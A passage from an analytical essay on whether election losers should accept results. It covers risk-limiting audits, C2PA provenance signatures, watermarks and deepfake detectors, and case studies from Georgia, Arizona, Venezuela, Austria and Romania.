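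An audit will also confirm a false total if an attacker gets into the place where the ballots are stored and swaps enough of them to match it. Comparing the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in helps to catch added or removed ballots, but not one-for-one swaps. Even this comparison can depend on software. Rivest gives the example of electronic sign-in lists with no paper copy, which force officials to trust a program's count of how many people voted.

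Machine-marked ballots are a harder problem. Many voters choose on a touchscreen that prints their ballot, and some don't read the printout. Verified Voting notes that other machines show a paper record behind a plastic window, which voters may or may not check. Suppose a hacked machine changes 5,100 printed ballots and one voter in 20 notices. Poll workers then hear 255 complaints, each looking like a voter's own mistake. Even if all those voters get new ballots, 4,845 false ones go into the box, and a perfect hand count will include them.

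Rivest still classes such machines as software independent because he assumes that enough voters will check their votes for someone to detect the fault. He accepts that the voters who notice may have no tangible proof. That is a weak basis for losers' consent, because officials would have to decide whether a few hundred complaints justified rerunning an election. Lindeman and Stark consider hand-marked ballots the best record to audit.

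An audit can also come too late. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* points out that a review after officials have certified the result cannot limit the risk of certifying the wrong winner. For this reason, Verified Voting (2025) describes a risk-limiting audit as one that corrects a wrong outcome before certification. A later review may still help officials run the next election better.

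### How widely officials used audits in 2026

Every American state checks some of its ballots after an election, but only seven required risk-limiting audits as of August 2026, according to MIT Election Lab. Another 36 required traditional audits, in which officials typically recount a fixed share of ballots or precincts. Checking 1 percent of ballots may be far more than is needed to confirm a landslide but far too little to confirm a close race. Texas officials count 16 states that use risk-limiting audits, but they probably include states where such audits are optional, as they are in Ohio, Oregon and Washington.

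Texas held its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026 and included the Senate race among those it checked. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Democrat James Talarico had beaten Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. At a 5 percent risk limit, ballot polling would need about 420 ballots on average to confirm a margin that wide. The legislature had ordered these audits in 2021, before anyone knew who would benefit.

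A random sample of a few hundred ballots is strong evidence when the margin is 12 points, and rolling dice to select the ballots prevents officials from choosing which ones to check. Critics rejected sampling altogether. Lara Logan, a former television correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" and demanded a check of every ballot. The activist Joe Oltmann wrote, "A dice roll is not an audit." They are wrong about the statistics, but 420 ballots is about 0.004 percent of the votes in that race, and it isn't obvious to most people why that should be enough.

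Georgia officials hand-counted over a million ballots across 20 contests, and their count matched the reported results in 99.98 percent of cases, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Colorado officials announced before the November 25 deadline for counties to certify that their audit had found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

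### Whether audits persuade losers

In theory, audits should greatly strengthen losers' consent. The party in the earlier example would win half of all fair contests but fears that someone will fix the next count. If it thinks the chance of that is 60 percent, its chance of winning next time is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Accepting defeat is then worth 38, so the party prefers a revolt worth 40. A risk-limiting audit with a 5 percent limit would let at most one in 20 of those thefts succeed. The party's chance of winning would rise to about 0.485, and accepting defeat would be worth about 64, more than the revolt.

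That only works if the party believes the audit. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) tested how 2,000 Americans respond to audit results. Everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. Some also read that audits had not changed the outcome. Others read this too, and that one state's audit had found a difference of 0.02 percent or 1 percent in the vote total.

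Merely mentioning audits had no measurable effect. Giving a number for the discrepancy raised confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won, by about 0.17 standard deviations for the smaller discrepancy and 0.16 for the larger. These effects are small, and the evidence for them is not strong, because they were the only two of nine comparisons to pass the usual statistical threshold, and neither passed by much. Confidence that the election was accurate and secure did not measurably change, nor did confidence that officials had counted votes as voters intended.

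Republicans in that experiment were on the losing side, since the winner was always a Democrat. They also had more doubts about the count. Most Democrats thought officials miscount fewer than 1 percent of ballots, but only 13 percent of Republicans agreed, and most Republicans put the figure above 5 percent. Even so, Jaffe and colleagues found that Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted similarly to news that an imperfect count had still identified the right winner. An audit seems to increase losers' trust slightly without closing the gap between them and the winners.

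How officials run an audit may affect trust more than what they find. In a second experiment, the same people chose which of two imaginary counties had the more trustworthy result. Publishing the audit's results increased trust the most, while discrepancies of 0, 10 or 100 ballots made no consistent difference. People also trusted counties that audited 10 percent of their ballots more than counties that audited 1 percent. In the Texas Senate race, 10 percent would be almost a million ballots, over 2,000 times as many as are statistically necessary to confirm the winner. A state that wants to persuade losers may therefore have good reason to audit more ballots than it needs to confirm who won.

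Republicans and independents strongly preferred to have an outside contractor do the counting rather than election officials, while Democrats trusted contractors less.

Other research finds that audits can raise trust, but mainly in the places they cover. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* describes a survey of more than 6,000 Americans just before the 2024 election. Some saw a picture summarising a real local audit, and others saw a picture about recycling. The audit summaries raised confidence in elections in the audited jurisdiction, most of all among independents, but not in elections in the participants' own area, in their state or nationwide. This limitation is serious because losing voters tend to trust their local count and suspect distant ones, so a Republican in rural Pennsylvania who doubts Philadelphia's count needs to see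 Philadelphia's audit.

The summary that explained the audit step by step worked better than the one that gave the results. Presentation also mattered in Florida, where Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026), in *Election Transparency*, surveyed 2,439 voters. Some saw an audit report from their own county, and others explored an interactive site with images of ballots from Leon County. Case and colleagues conclude that seeing audits can increase confidence and that interactive formats show promise. But they asked about an election in which Donald Trump had won Florida, so most of the Republicans in the study had no reason to be upset about the result.

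During the 2024 campaign, Thad Kousser and colleagues ran a public information campaign for conservative voters in Texas. The effort did not raise their general confidence in elections, although it may have slightly increased their trust in voting by mail, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. Similar messages had produced large gains in survey experiments, where participants have to look at them.

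Verified Voting cites a national survey in which 61 percent of voters wanted risk-limiting audits in their state after learning about them, and 14 percent did not. Losers find it harder to dismiss an audit if they agreed to the procedure before the election.

### Georgia's hand count and the Maricopa review

Georgia and Arizona both re-examined the 2020 presidential vote by hand, and both counts confirmed that Joe Biden had won more votes than Donald Trump. The counts differed in who did the work, what rules they followed and whether the count could have changed the official result.

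A 2019 Georgia law required an audit before certification. Biden led the state's 2020 presidential vote by about a quarter of a percentage point, so ballot polling at a 5 percent risk limit would have needed about a million ballots on average. The secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, a Republican who had supported Trump, decided that counties should count all of the roughly 5 million ballots by hand. County workers did this within about a week, in public view and with monitors from both parties. They found several thousand ballots that a few counties had failed to count the first time. Adding these narrowed Biden's lead to about 12,000 votes, and the state then certified the result.

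The audit found missing ballots, which shows that it could catch errors that hurt the losing candidate. But most Georgians had voted on touchscreens that printed their ballots, and the hand count could not check whether those printouts matched the voters' choices.

In Arizona, the Republican majority in the state Senate obtained Maricopa County's 2.1 million ballots in 2021, after Biden had taken office. It hired Cyber Ninjas, a security company with no experience of auditing elections, whose chief executive had promoted claims that the election was stolen. Trump's allies raised most of the money. The company changed its procedures during the review, which lasted about five months. Workers even examined ballots for bamboo fibres because of a rumour that someone had flown in fakes from Asia. The hand count found that Biden's lead in the county was 360 votes larger than the official result.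 But the company's report also listed supposed irregularities, which county officials disputed and Trump cited as proof of fraud.

The rules of a risk-limiting audit set the threshold for passing before anyone draws a ballot, so the losing side can see it in advance. Without a fixed threshold, an auditor who finds no missing votes can go on to check the paper, the signatures or the computer logs until something looks odd, which will always happen in a county with 2 million ballots.

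Independence matters because a count is informative only if its result depends on the ballots. Cyber Ninjas' total was fairly persuasive because it went against what the company's backers wanted. If the company had announced that Trump had won, Democrats would have had good reason to dismiss it. Raffensperger's count was also credible partly because he announced his own candidate's defeat. A better arrangement would be credible whoever won. It would let both parties watch every step and repeat the calculation, so that the loser doesn't have to trust whoever is in charge.

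Jaffe and colleagues think the Arizona review and a similar one in Wisconsin explain why the parties now disagree about outside contractors. So a badly run audit may have made it harder for the parties to agree on the next one.

Some people on the losing side in 2024 also objected that auditors lacked independence. In *Auditing the Audits* (Griffiths, 2026), the campaign group Election Truth Alliance complains that the officials who run American elections usually certify them too, with no equivalent of the independent auditors who inspect public companies. That is a reasonable criticism of how states organise audits, but it isn't evidence that any count was wrong. For 2020, *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez et al., 2025) combined audit results from different states and found the count accurate.

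Georgia's careful hand count did not secure the loser's consent. On January 2, 2021, after a further recount by machine, Trump called Raffensperger and asked him to "find" enough votes to overturn Biden's win. When Republican governor Brian Kemp signed a new election law that March, he still spoke of a "crisis of confidence", according to MIT Election Lab's *Voter confidence*. But the hand count gave Raffensperger a firm basis for refusing and left Trump's lawyers with little to say about the machines. An audit can protect a result by convincing the officials and judges who must act on it, even if many losing voters remain unconvinced.

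### What a correct count cannot settle

An audit can show that officials counted the ballots correctly, but not that the voters were informed, eligible or free from deception. Voters kept at home by a fake call leave no ballots to audit, and voters tricked into switching sides by an AI-made video still cast genuine ballots that should be counted. Courts decide whether such deception could ever justify a new election. Rivest limits software independence in the same way. A touchscreen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter might sway voters, but there is no correct outcome for the software to corrupt until a voter has chosen.

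An audit can't check whether voters were eligible, because the ballot is secret. Once a ballot is in the box, nobody can tell whether a citizen cast it. Officials have to check eligibility earlier, when people register, sign in or return a mail ballot. Part of Logan's complaint about the Texas audit was that the state should also have checked voters' citizenship against government and private databases, and counting every ballot by hand would not have resolved that.

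Many losing voters in 2026 had doubts of this kind, about mail ballots and noncitizen voting, and an audit can show only that officials accurately counted the mail ballots in the boxes. It also cannot establish whether a video of the counting hall or a tally sheet posted online is authentic, although people can compare the tally sheets with an audited total. An audit is a much better answer to Trump's claim about the machines.

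## How records and recordings can be shown to be genuine

One way to check where a video of a counting hall came from is to look at its provenance data. This is signed information attached to the file that records who made it, with what tool, and what changes they made. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose an election office films its count with a camera that supports the standard, then trims the footage and posts it online.

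The camera first records the scene and writes statements about the file, such as when, where and on what device it made the recording.

It then hashes the footage with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same number, but altering a single pixel gives a completely different one. A random file has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a match.

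Next, the camera signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to its owner. C2PA (2025) chose existing formats, including X.509, the kind of certificate that websites use. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification also allows a trusted outside service to add a time-stamp, so that people can check years later that the certificate was valid when the camera signed.

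When staff trim the video or blur a voter's face, editing software that supports the standard adds a second record, with its own hash, signature and list of edits, and keeps the camera's record inside it. C2PA recommends adding this record when someone exports the finished file rather than after every small change. Viewers usually receive only the edited video, so they can't recompute the original's hash and have to trust the editing software, which checked the original on import and recorded the result. An office that expects suspicion would do well to publish the untrimmed footage too.

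Finally, the viewer's app recomputes the hash, checks it against the signed one, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA states that the signature does not show whether the content is true. Someone could point a signing camera at actors, or at a good screen playing an AI-made video, and the signature would still be valid. The core standard also doesn't cover people's identities, so a record may identify the camera but not who was holding it.

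Cameras can also sign images they didn't take. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign an image from another source. Revoking the certificates was the right response, but it cast doubt on genuine photographs that people had signed with them.

Provenance data is most useful against impostors. If a fake announcement circulates under an election office's name, or someone doctors the office's footage, the office can point to its signed version. Provenance data is much less useful for persuading a voter who thinks the office itself is crooked, because the signature only confirms that the footage came from that office.

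A missing signature is usually very weak evidence that a clip is fake, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose 95 percent of clips of a count are real, and that 98 percent of real clips and all fakes are unsigned. Learning that a clip is unsigned then lowers the chance that it is real only to 94.9 percent. But if the clip is presented as coming from an office that signs 90 percent of its footage, the chance falls to about 66 percent. An office that starts signing its videos therefore has to sign nearly all of them, or its unsigned footage will look suspicious. A voter's unsigned phone video should not arouse the same suspicion.

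### Weaknesses in some cryptography

Digital signatures are only as secure as the cryptography behind them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The statement does not show that anyone can forge provenance signatures.

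Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. C2PA plans to add ML-DSA, a signature method from the newer US standards, once common software libraries support it.

Even so, a losing candidate could cite the joint statement to claim that signed footage of the count no longer proves anything. Few voters could judge that claim, and the companies are withholding details that would help experts answer it.

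### Watermarks, AI labels and detectors

Provenance data is easy to lose. Screenshots don't include it, and many sites discard it when they compress an upload. The compressed picture looks the same but no longer matches the signed hash, according to imgkey, a website about the C2PA standard. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it again by reading an invisible watermark or matching the image's visual fingerprint.

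A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound. Some AI companies add one to everything their tools produce. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it can survive compression, but people can remove it deliberately. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked images and used a generative model to rebuild them. This removed 93 to 99 percent of the marks left by one sturdy method, while ordinary attacks removed at most 3 percent.

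Watermarks can also make genuine footage look fake. Someone who wants to discredit a real video of a vote count could sharpen it with an AI tool that adds a watermark, then share the marked copy.

Detectors look for traces that AI generators leave by accident. They can miss fakes or flag genuine files, and the second error matters a great deal when most footage is real. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine clips. If 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, it flags 45 fakes and about 48 genuine clips, so more than half of the clips it flags are real.

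Actual error rates depend heavily on the test. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online. On a standard score of how well a detector separates real from fake, leading open-source detectors did about 50 percent worse on video, 48 percent worse on audio and 45 percent worse on images than on older academic tests. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. These figures are for fakes from 2024, and a detector's score can drop again whenever a new generator appears. With detectors this unreliable, analyses of the same recording can conflict, as they did for the Hondurasgate recordings.

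| Method | What a positive result shows | What the absence of one shows | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance data | Who signed the file, and that it has not changed since | Nothing, unless the supposed source signs nearly everything | Screenshots, compression, misused keys |
| Watermark | A particular company's AI tool made or altered the file | Little, because many tools add no mark | Rebuilding the image with AI |
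| Visible AI label | Somebody declared that the file is AI-made | Little, because forgers don't add labels | Cropping |
| Detector | The file resembles known fakes | The file doesn't resemble known fakes | Compression, new generators |

### Whether labels change minds

Labelling information as AI-made can make people believe it less, even when it is true. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

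Yet the same kind of label did not make arguments less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no measurable difference, although most readers believed it. The two results are compatible because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, while the credibility of a report of an event depends on its source. So labeling an AI-written campaign message will probably do little, but labeling a video of supposed fraud might do more.

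A video may influence people even when they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still used the confession to judge the person's guilt after a specific warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning.

Another concern with provenance data is that people will lose trust in honest material whose record is damaged. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested this with 595 people in the United States and Britain who browsed a mock social media feed. Seeing a file's history often made people doubt deceptive images and videos, as intended. But when the history was incomplete or invalid, people sometimes disbelieved honest media too. This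 is a serious problem for election offices, because ordinary sharing can leave a genuine video with an incomplete or invalid history.

How people judge unlabelled files probably depends on what they think the labels are for. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Viewers who expect fakes to be labelled are more likely to believe an unlabelled fake, and those who expect genuine footage to be labelled are more likely to doubt it when the label is missing. C2PA says it doesn't want the standard to create two tiers of media, but it can't control what viewers conclude. None of these experiments used footage of an election count or asked losing voters whether they accepted a result.

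### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, and requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they have done so. Both rules took effect on August 2, 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus left these transparency duties in place, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), and Ropes & Gray, another law firm, calls them largely untouched. Some companies had expected a delay because the Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027.

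As an exception, generative systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. That grace period has just ended, so it is too early to know how well companies comply. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and content published before the start date does not need to be labeled.

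The rules will mostly affect people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. A forger can run an open model at home and remove the marking, and the duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use. But if marking becomes common among law-abiding companies, it will at least help people identify casual fakes made with popular tools.

Most US states require a disclaimer on AI-made political ads, though few such ads carried one in 2026. California has gone further by regulating the tools. Under a 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act, from August 2026 large AI providers must put hidden disclosures in their output and offer a free tool for detecting them. From 2027, large platforms must show users available provenance data, and from 2028, camera makers must offer the option of recording it. The duty on platforms could matter most, since much provenance data is lost when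 files are shared.

State laws that restrict deceptive political content have had trouble in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label such content, and the judge held that it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The other restricted distributing deceptive content, including fakes of election officials and ballots for up to 60 days after a vote, and he held that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Such rulings leave American election offices to rebut most fakes themselves. A law that requires a tool to attach neutral information is probably easier to defend than one that makes officials or judges decide which political videos are deceptive.

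### The torn-up ballots in Bucks County

On October 24, 2024, twelve days before the US presidential election, a video spread on X that appeared to show someone opening mail ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up votes for Donald Trump and setting aside votes for Kamala Harris. The county's board of elections announced the same day that the envelopes and ballots were clearly not the ones it used. Local Republicans also called the video a fake, although their candidate was the supposed victim. The next day the FBI, CISA and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies said that Russian actors had made it.

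Somebody seems to have staged the video with printed props, so an AI detector could have been right to find no AI in it, and a signing camera could have given it a valid signature. The paper in the video showed that it was fake. Thousands of voters in the county had real envelopes at home and could compare them with those in the video without having to trust the board.

A more careful forger could have obtained a genuine envelope. The board would then have had to trace the ballots, for example through the bar codes that link return envelopes to voters, and ask those voters whether their ballots had arrived. That takes longer, and officials would have no time for it if a video were released the night before an election. They would also have less federal help now that CISA has stopped doing this work.

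### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela, the opposition had the evidence. On July 29, 2024, the National Electoral Council declared President Nicolás Maduro re-elected with 51.2 percent of the vote, against 44.2 percent for Edmundo González. The council published no results by polling station and blamed a cyberattack. The opposition then posted tally sheets from 24,532 of the country's 30,026 voting machines. The sheets showed González winning by more than two to one.

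In *Observation of the 2024 Presidential Election in Venezuela* (2025), the Carter Center, an American organisation that observed the vote, explains how the machines produced these sheets. After polls closed, poll workers and party agents signed on the touchscreen with their fingers. The machine printed the totals and signatures on security paper, along with a hash specific to that machine, a digital signature and a QR code containing the same totals. It also printed copies for the parties, and the opposition's volunteers collected and photographed theirs.

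Some of these marks are stronger evidence than others. Anyone can make a QR code that matches a false total, so a matching code mainly rules out copying errors. A digital signature is much harder to forge because it requires the machine's private key, but outsiders can't check it without the matching public key. Investigators can find and question the people who signed by hand.

Several groups examined the sheets:

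- The Carter Center's team inspected original sheets and found every expected security feature. It also compared the opposition's data with photographs of the sheets from 100 randomly chosen polling stations and found no discrepancies.
- Colombian election observers extracted data from 21,952 sheets and found that the QR codes matched, according to MOE Colombia's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents* (2024). They also looked into a rumour about repeated signatures. In at least 100 sheets, they found one case of similar-looking signatures, which only a handwriting expert could settle.
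- Four experts sent by the United Nations reviewed a small sample. UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) says that every sheet had all the security features, which together would be very hard to fabricate. The panel did not check the vote totals.
- Associated Press journalists extracted data from 96 percent of the sheets the opposition had supplied, and their results cast doubt on the official outcome, according to PBS.

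The opposition also could not have made a losing González look like the winner by publishing only genuine sheets that favoured him. He led by 3,915,001 votes on the published sheets, and the polling stations without published sheets had only 3,576,544 registered voters. If all of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 338,457 votes.

MOE Colombia made a similar calculation from the council's own figure for total votes cast and reached the same conclusion. It also found a more direct contradiction. The council said González had 5.33 million votes with about 97 percent of sheets counted, but he had 6.39 million on the 73 percent that MOE Colombia had read. Counting more sheets can't reduce a candidate's total, so either the opposition forged sheets on a huge scale or the council's result was false.

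The government alleged forgery. The Carter Center found this implausible, partly because the photographs varied as much as expected from thousands of volunteers using their own phones. That was a good argument in 2024, but it would be weaker today because an image generator can produce thousands of varied photographs of documents. Future observers will need to rely more on paper originals and on copies held by opponents.

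The ruling party had such copies. CBS News reports that Jennie Lincoln, who led the Carter Center's mission, told diplomats that the party's poll watchers had the same information. If the opposition had forged its sheets, the government could have published a few thousand of its own to prove it. Neither the party nor the council produced any. The council also cancelled three planned post-election audits. One would have compared the memories of a sample of machines with the tally sheets, the central totals and the paper receipts that voters had put in ballot boxes.

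### Why the proof did not remove Maduro

Evidence can change a court's ruling only if the judges are free to rule either way. Maduro asked the Supreme Tribunal of Justice to verify the result. The tribunal examined the electoral council's material behind closed doors, excluded opposition agents and did not publish its method. On August 22 it confirmed his victory. Independent experts called the justice system "clearly subordinated" to Maduro and his allies, according to ABC News' *UN rights experts decry worsening repression in Venezuela*.

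The sheets also did not make resistance safe. They gave Venezuelans a public signal to rally around, and crowds took to the streets. But the UN panel noted reports of more than 20 deaths and 1,000 detentions within five days of the election. A Venezuelan rights group cited by the Carter Center reported more than 1,500 arrests by August 20. The government still controlled the armed forces. González fled to Spain in September, and the opposition leader María Corina Machado went into hiding.

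The earlier model of self-interested losers helps explain why Maduro would refuse to give up power. He faced criminal charges in the United States, so leaving office could mean prison. If the threat of prison lowers the value of opposition in the worked example from 20 to −30, accepting defeat is worth 15 and revolt is worth 40, even if he has a 50% chance of winning next time. Better proof of the count doesn't change that calculation. Tally sheets can correct a loser's mistaken belief that he won, but Maduro's government had its own copies and probably knew that he had lost.

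The sheets settled the matter for many people outside the government. *From the 2024 election fraud to a new negotiation* (Singer, 2026) states without qualification that Maduro's claim of victory was false. But Maduro stayed in power until American troops removed him in January 2026, and his ally Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. The council still had not published its figures in July 2026, according to Runrun.es' *A dos años del 28J* (2026).

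Rodríguez promised in October that a "revamped" electoral authority would run new elections, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026), but she set no date (CNN Chile, *Elecciones en Venezuela*, 2026). The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, expects the vote in the third quarter of 2027, according to Otero's *Rubio dice que en diciembre estarán las instituciones básicas* (2026). By then González's voters will have waited three years for another election, even though they published the evidence of his win within days of the last one.

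## Whether manipulation of voters can justify annulling a result

Venezuela's opposition could prove its case because the official figures contradicted tally sheets that it held. A party that thinks AI deceived the voters has nothing comparable to publish. The ballots are genuine, and officials may have counted every one correctly. The party can still argue that the result doesn't bind it:

1. A result binds the losers only if it expresses voters' free choices.
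2. Covert manipulation with AI can prevent voters from choosing freely.
3. The losers cannot rule out that this happened.
4. Therefore the result does not bind them.

A losing party that wants a result annulled because the winner deceived voters is more like a runner whose rival took drugs than like someone tricked into signing a contract. A person who signs a contract because the other side lied can usually get out of it, which makes annulment look reasonable. But the deceived voters mostly voted for the winner, and the losing party itself was not deceived. The runner can complain that the rival broke a rule they had both accepted, and can ask the officials for a remedy, but can't simply claim the medal.

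### How free a choice has to be

Politicians have always misled voters, so if any deception freed losers from having to accept the result, no election would ever have been binding. The claim that losers are bound only if voters chose freely therefore needs a threshold for how much deception is too much. On Przeworski's account the claim is false, because losers may have good reason to accept even a coin toss. Free choice matters more to people who accept results because they think the procedure was fair.

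Falsehood is a poor threshold for annulling a result, because judges would have to decide which political claims were true. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), written by constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, calls it "currently hard to see" how the content of candidates' messages could justify annulment.

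A better threshold is whether voters and opponents had a chance to respond. When a party signs its attack ad, opponents can answer it and viewers can take the source into account. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that people do this, since ChatGPT persuaded them less once they thought it favoured the other party. Voters can't do this when the messages come from twenty thousand fake citizens whose funder is hidden.

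A cloned voice that sends people to the wrong polling place is a clearer case for annulment, because it stops them from voting rather than influencing their choice. Norway's constitution lets two-thirds of parliament order a new election if an extraordinary event has kept a significant part of the electorate from voting. The Venice Commission says such events include cyber-attacks and disinformation campaigns.

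### How much doubt is enough

Covert manipulation may deprive some voters of a free choice without changing who wins. A fake clip with 10 million views may have changed very few votes, since field experiments usually find that campaign messages have little effect. The losers therefore need evidence of how many people the manipulation reached, how much it changed their votes, and whether that change exceeded the margin.

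The mere possibility that voters were manipulated does not justify annulling a result. Nobody can rule out covert manipulation, so annulling on that basis would void every election, including any rerun. It would also invite sabotage, because a party that expected to lose could secretly pay for thousands of fake accounts praising its opponent, then expose them after the vote.

A court needs some level of doubt between mere possibility and certainty. Let P be the probability that manipulation changed the winner, A the harm of annulling a sound result, and U the harm of upholding an unsound one. Annulling does less expected harm if

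P > A / (A + U)

If annulling a sound result is as bad as upholding an unsound one, the court should annul when P, the probability that the result is unsound, is above 50 percent. If annulling a sound result is three times as bad, P has to be above 75 percent. People can disagree about which mistake is worse, because annulling a sound result takes a decision away from millions of people who did nothing wrong, while upholding an unsound one may put someone in office who will never hold another fair election. No court can put numbers on these harms, but a remote possibility that the result is unsound justifies annulment only if annulling a sound result does hardly any harm by comparison.

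### When the winners control the evidence

Losers can reasonably object that requiring proof rewards cheats who hide the evidence. Covert manipulation that decides an election may leave no evidence that a court can use. A chatbot's conversations are private, the operators can delete their accounts, and companies hold the logs. The prosecutors who could demand those logs may work for a government that won because of the manipulation.

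How informative it is when an investigation finds no manipulation depends on how honest the investigator is. Suppose the losers think there is a 20 percent chance that manipulation decided the election. If an honest investigator who would find evidence of it four times in five reports none, their estimate should fall to about 5 percent. If the investigator would have reported none regardless, it should stay at 20 percent.

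A worthless investigation leaves the losers with the suspicion they started with, not with certainty that the election was manipulated. It also gives them good reason to demand a better investigator and access to the platforms' data. If the government refuses, its refusal is some evidence against it. The burden of explaining should then fall on whoever holds the records, since the losers can't produce them.

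Even if the losers could prove all their claims of manipulation, they would be entitled to ask a court for a new vote, but not to ignore its ruling. Where no independent court exists, as in Venezuela, losers may have grounds for resistance, but those grounds do not depend on AI.

### Austria's postal votes

Alexander Van der Bellen beat Norbert Hofer by 30,863 votes in Austria's presidential runoff of May 2016. Hofer's party challenged the result, and the Austrian Constitutional Court (2016) annulled it. The law allowed only district election boards, which include party nominees, to open and count postal ballots, starting no earlier than 9 a.m. on the day after the election. In eleven districts, staff had opened or counted ballots too early or without the full board.

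The breaches in those districts affected 77,769 votes. The court asked what would have happened if all of them had gone to Hofer. He would have won by 53,738 votes, so the breaches could have changed the outcome.

The court did not ask how likely it was that manipulation had changed the result. No witness had noticed any sign of manipulation. Someone trying to reverse the result would have had to switch more than 15,400 ballots between the candidates, over a third of Van der Bellen's valid postal votes in the districts at issue.

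The purpose of the broken rules justifies a test that would otherwise look far too lenient. The court reasoned that the law tries to rule out opportunities for abuse because individuals can hardly ever prove a specific case, and that the state itself might be the one cheating. This partly answers the losers' complaint about missing proof. Hofer's party had to show that officials had broken a safeguard and that the number of exposed ballots exceeded the winning margin, but not that anyone had tampered with a ballot.

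This test doesn't fit votes influenced by persuasion, because nobody can match a view of a fake video to a vote. The ballot is secret, and the viewer may not have voted at all. An envelope that staff opened too early, by contrast, contains a particular vote that somebody could have altered. If a court counted every viewer as an affected vote, one widely viewed fake video would be enough to annul a landslide result.

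Annulment is easier to justify when manipulation keeps people at home than when it changes how they vote, because election offices often record who voted but not whom they voted for. Suppose phone records identify 30,000 supporters of one candidate who received a fake call saying their polling place had moved. If 60 percent of them voted, compared with 70 percent of similar supporters who got no call, the calls probably lost the candidate about 3,000 votes. If the candidate lost by 1,000, that would be a strong case for a new election.

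The Austrian court also annulled the result on a second ground, though nobody could count how many votes it had affected. From about 1 p.m. on election day, the election authority had sent partial results to about 20 media organisations and research institutes, and some of these results spread on social media before polls closed. The court held that this could have influenced voters and, in such a close race, the outcome.

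But it applied that reasoning only to the state. It held that the principle of free elections is not meant to prevent purely private influence on voters, even on large numbers of them. On that view, an AI campaign paid for by a private donor would not be a reason to annul the result.

The court's president said the ruling "serves only to strengthen trust", according to DW's *Austria's presidential election annulled* (2016). When the same two candidates stood again in December, Van der Bellen won by almost 350,000 votes and Hofer conceded that evening. Hofer's supporters had received the remedy they asked for, which must have made the second defeat harder to dispute, though the much wider margin probably helped too.

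### Romania's first round and the intelligence notes

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election because of how the campaign was conducted. In the first round, on November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled poorly, came first with 22.94 percent. Elena Lasconi came second, and the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, missed the runoff by fewer than 3,000 votes.

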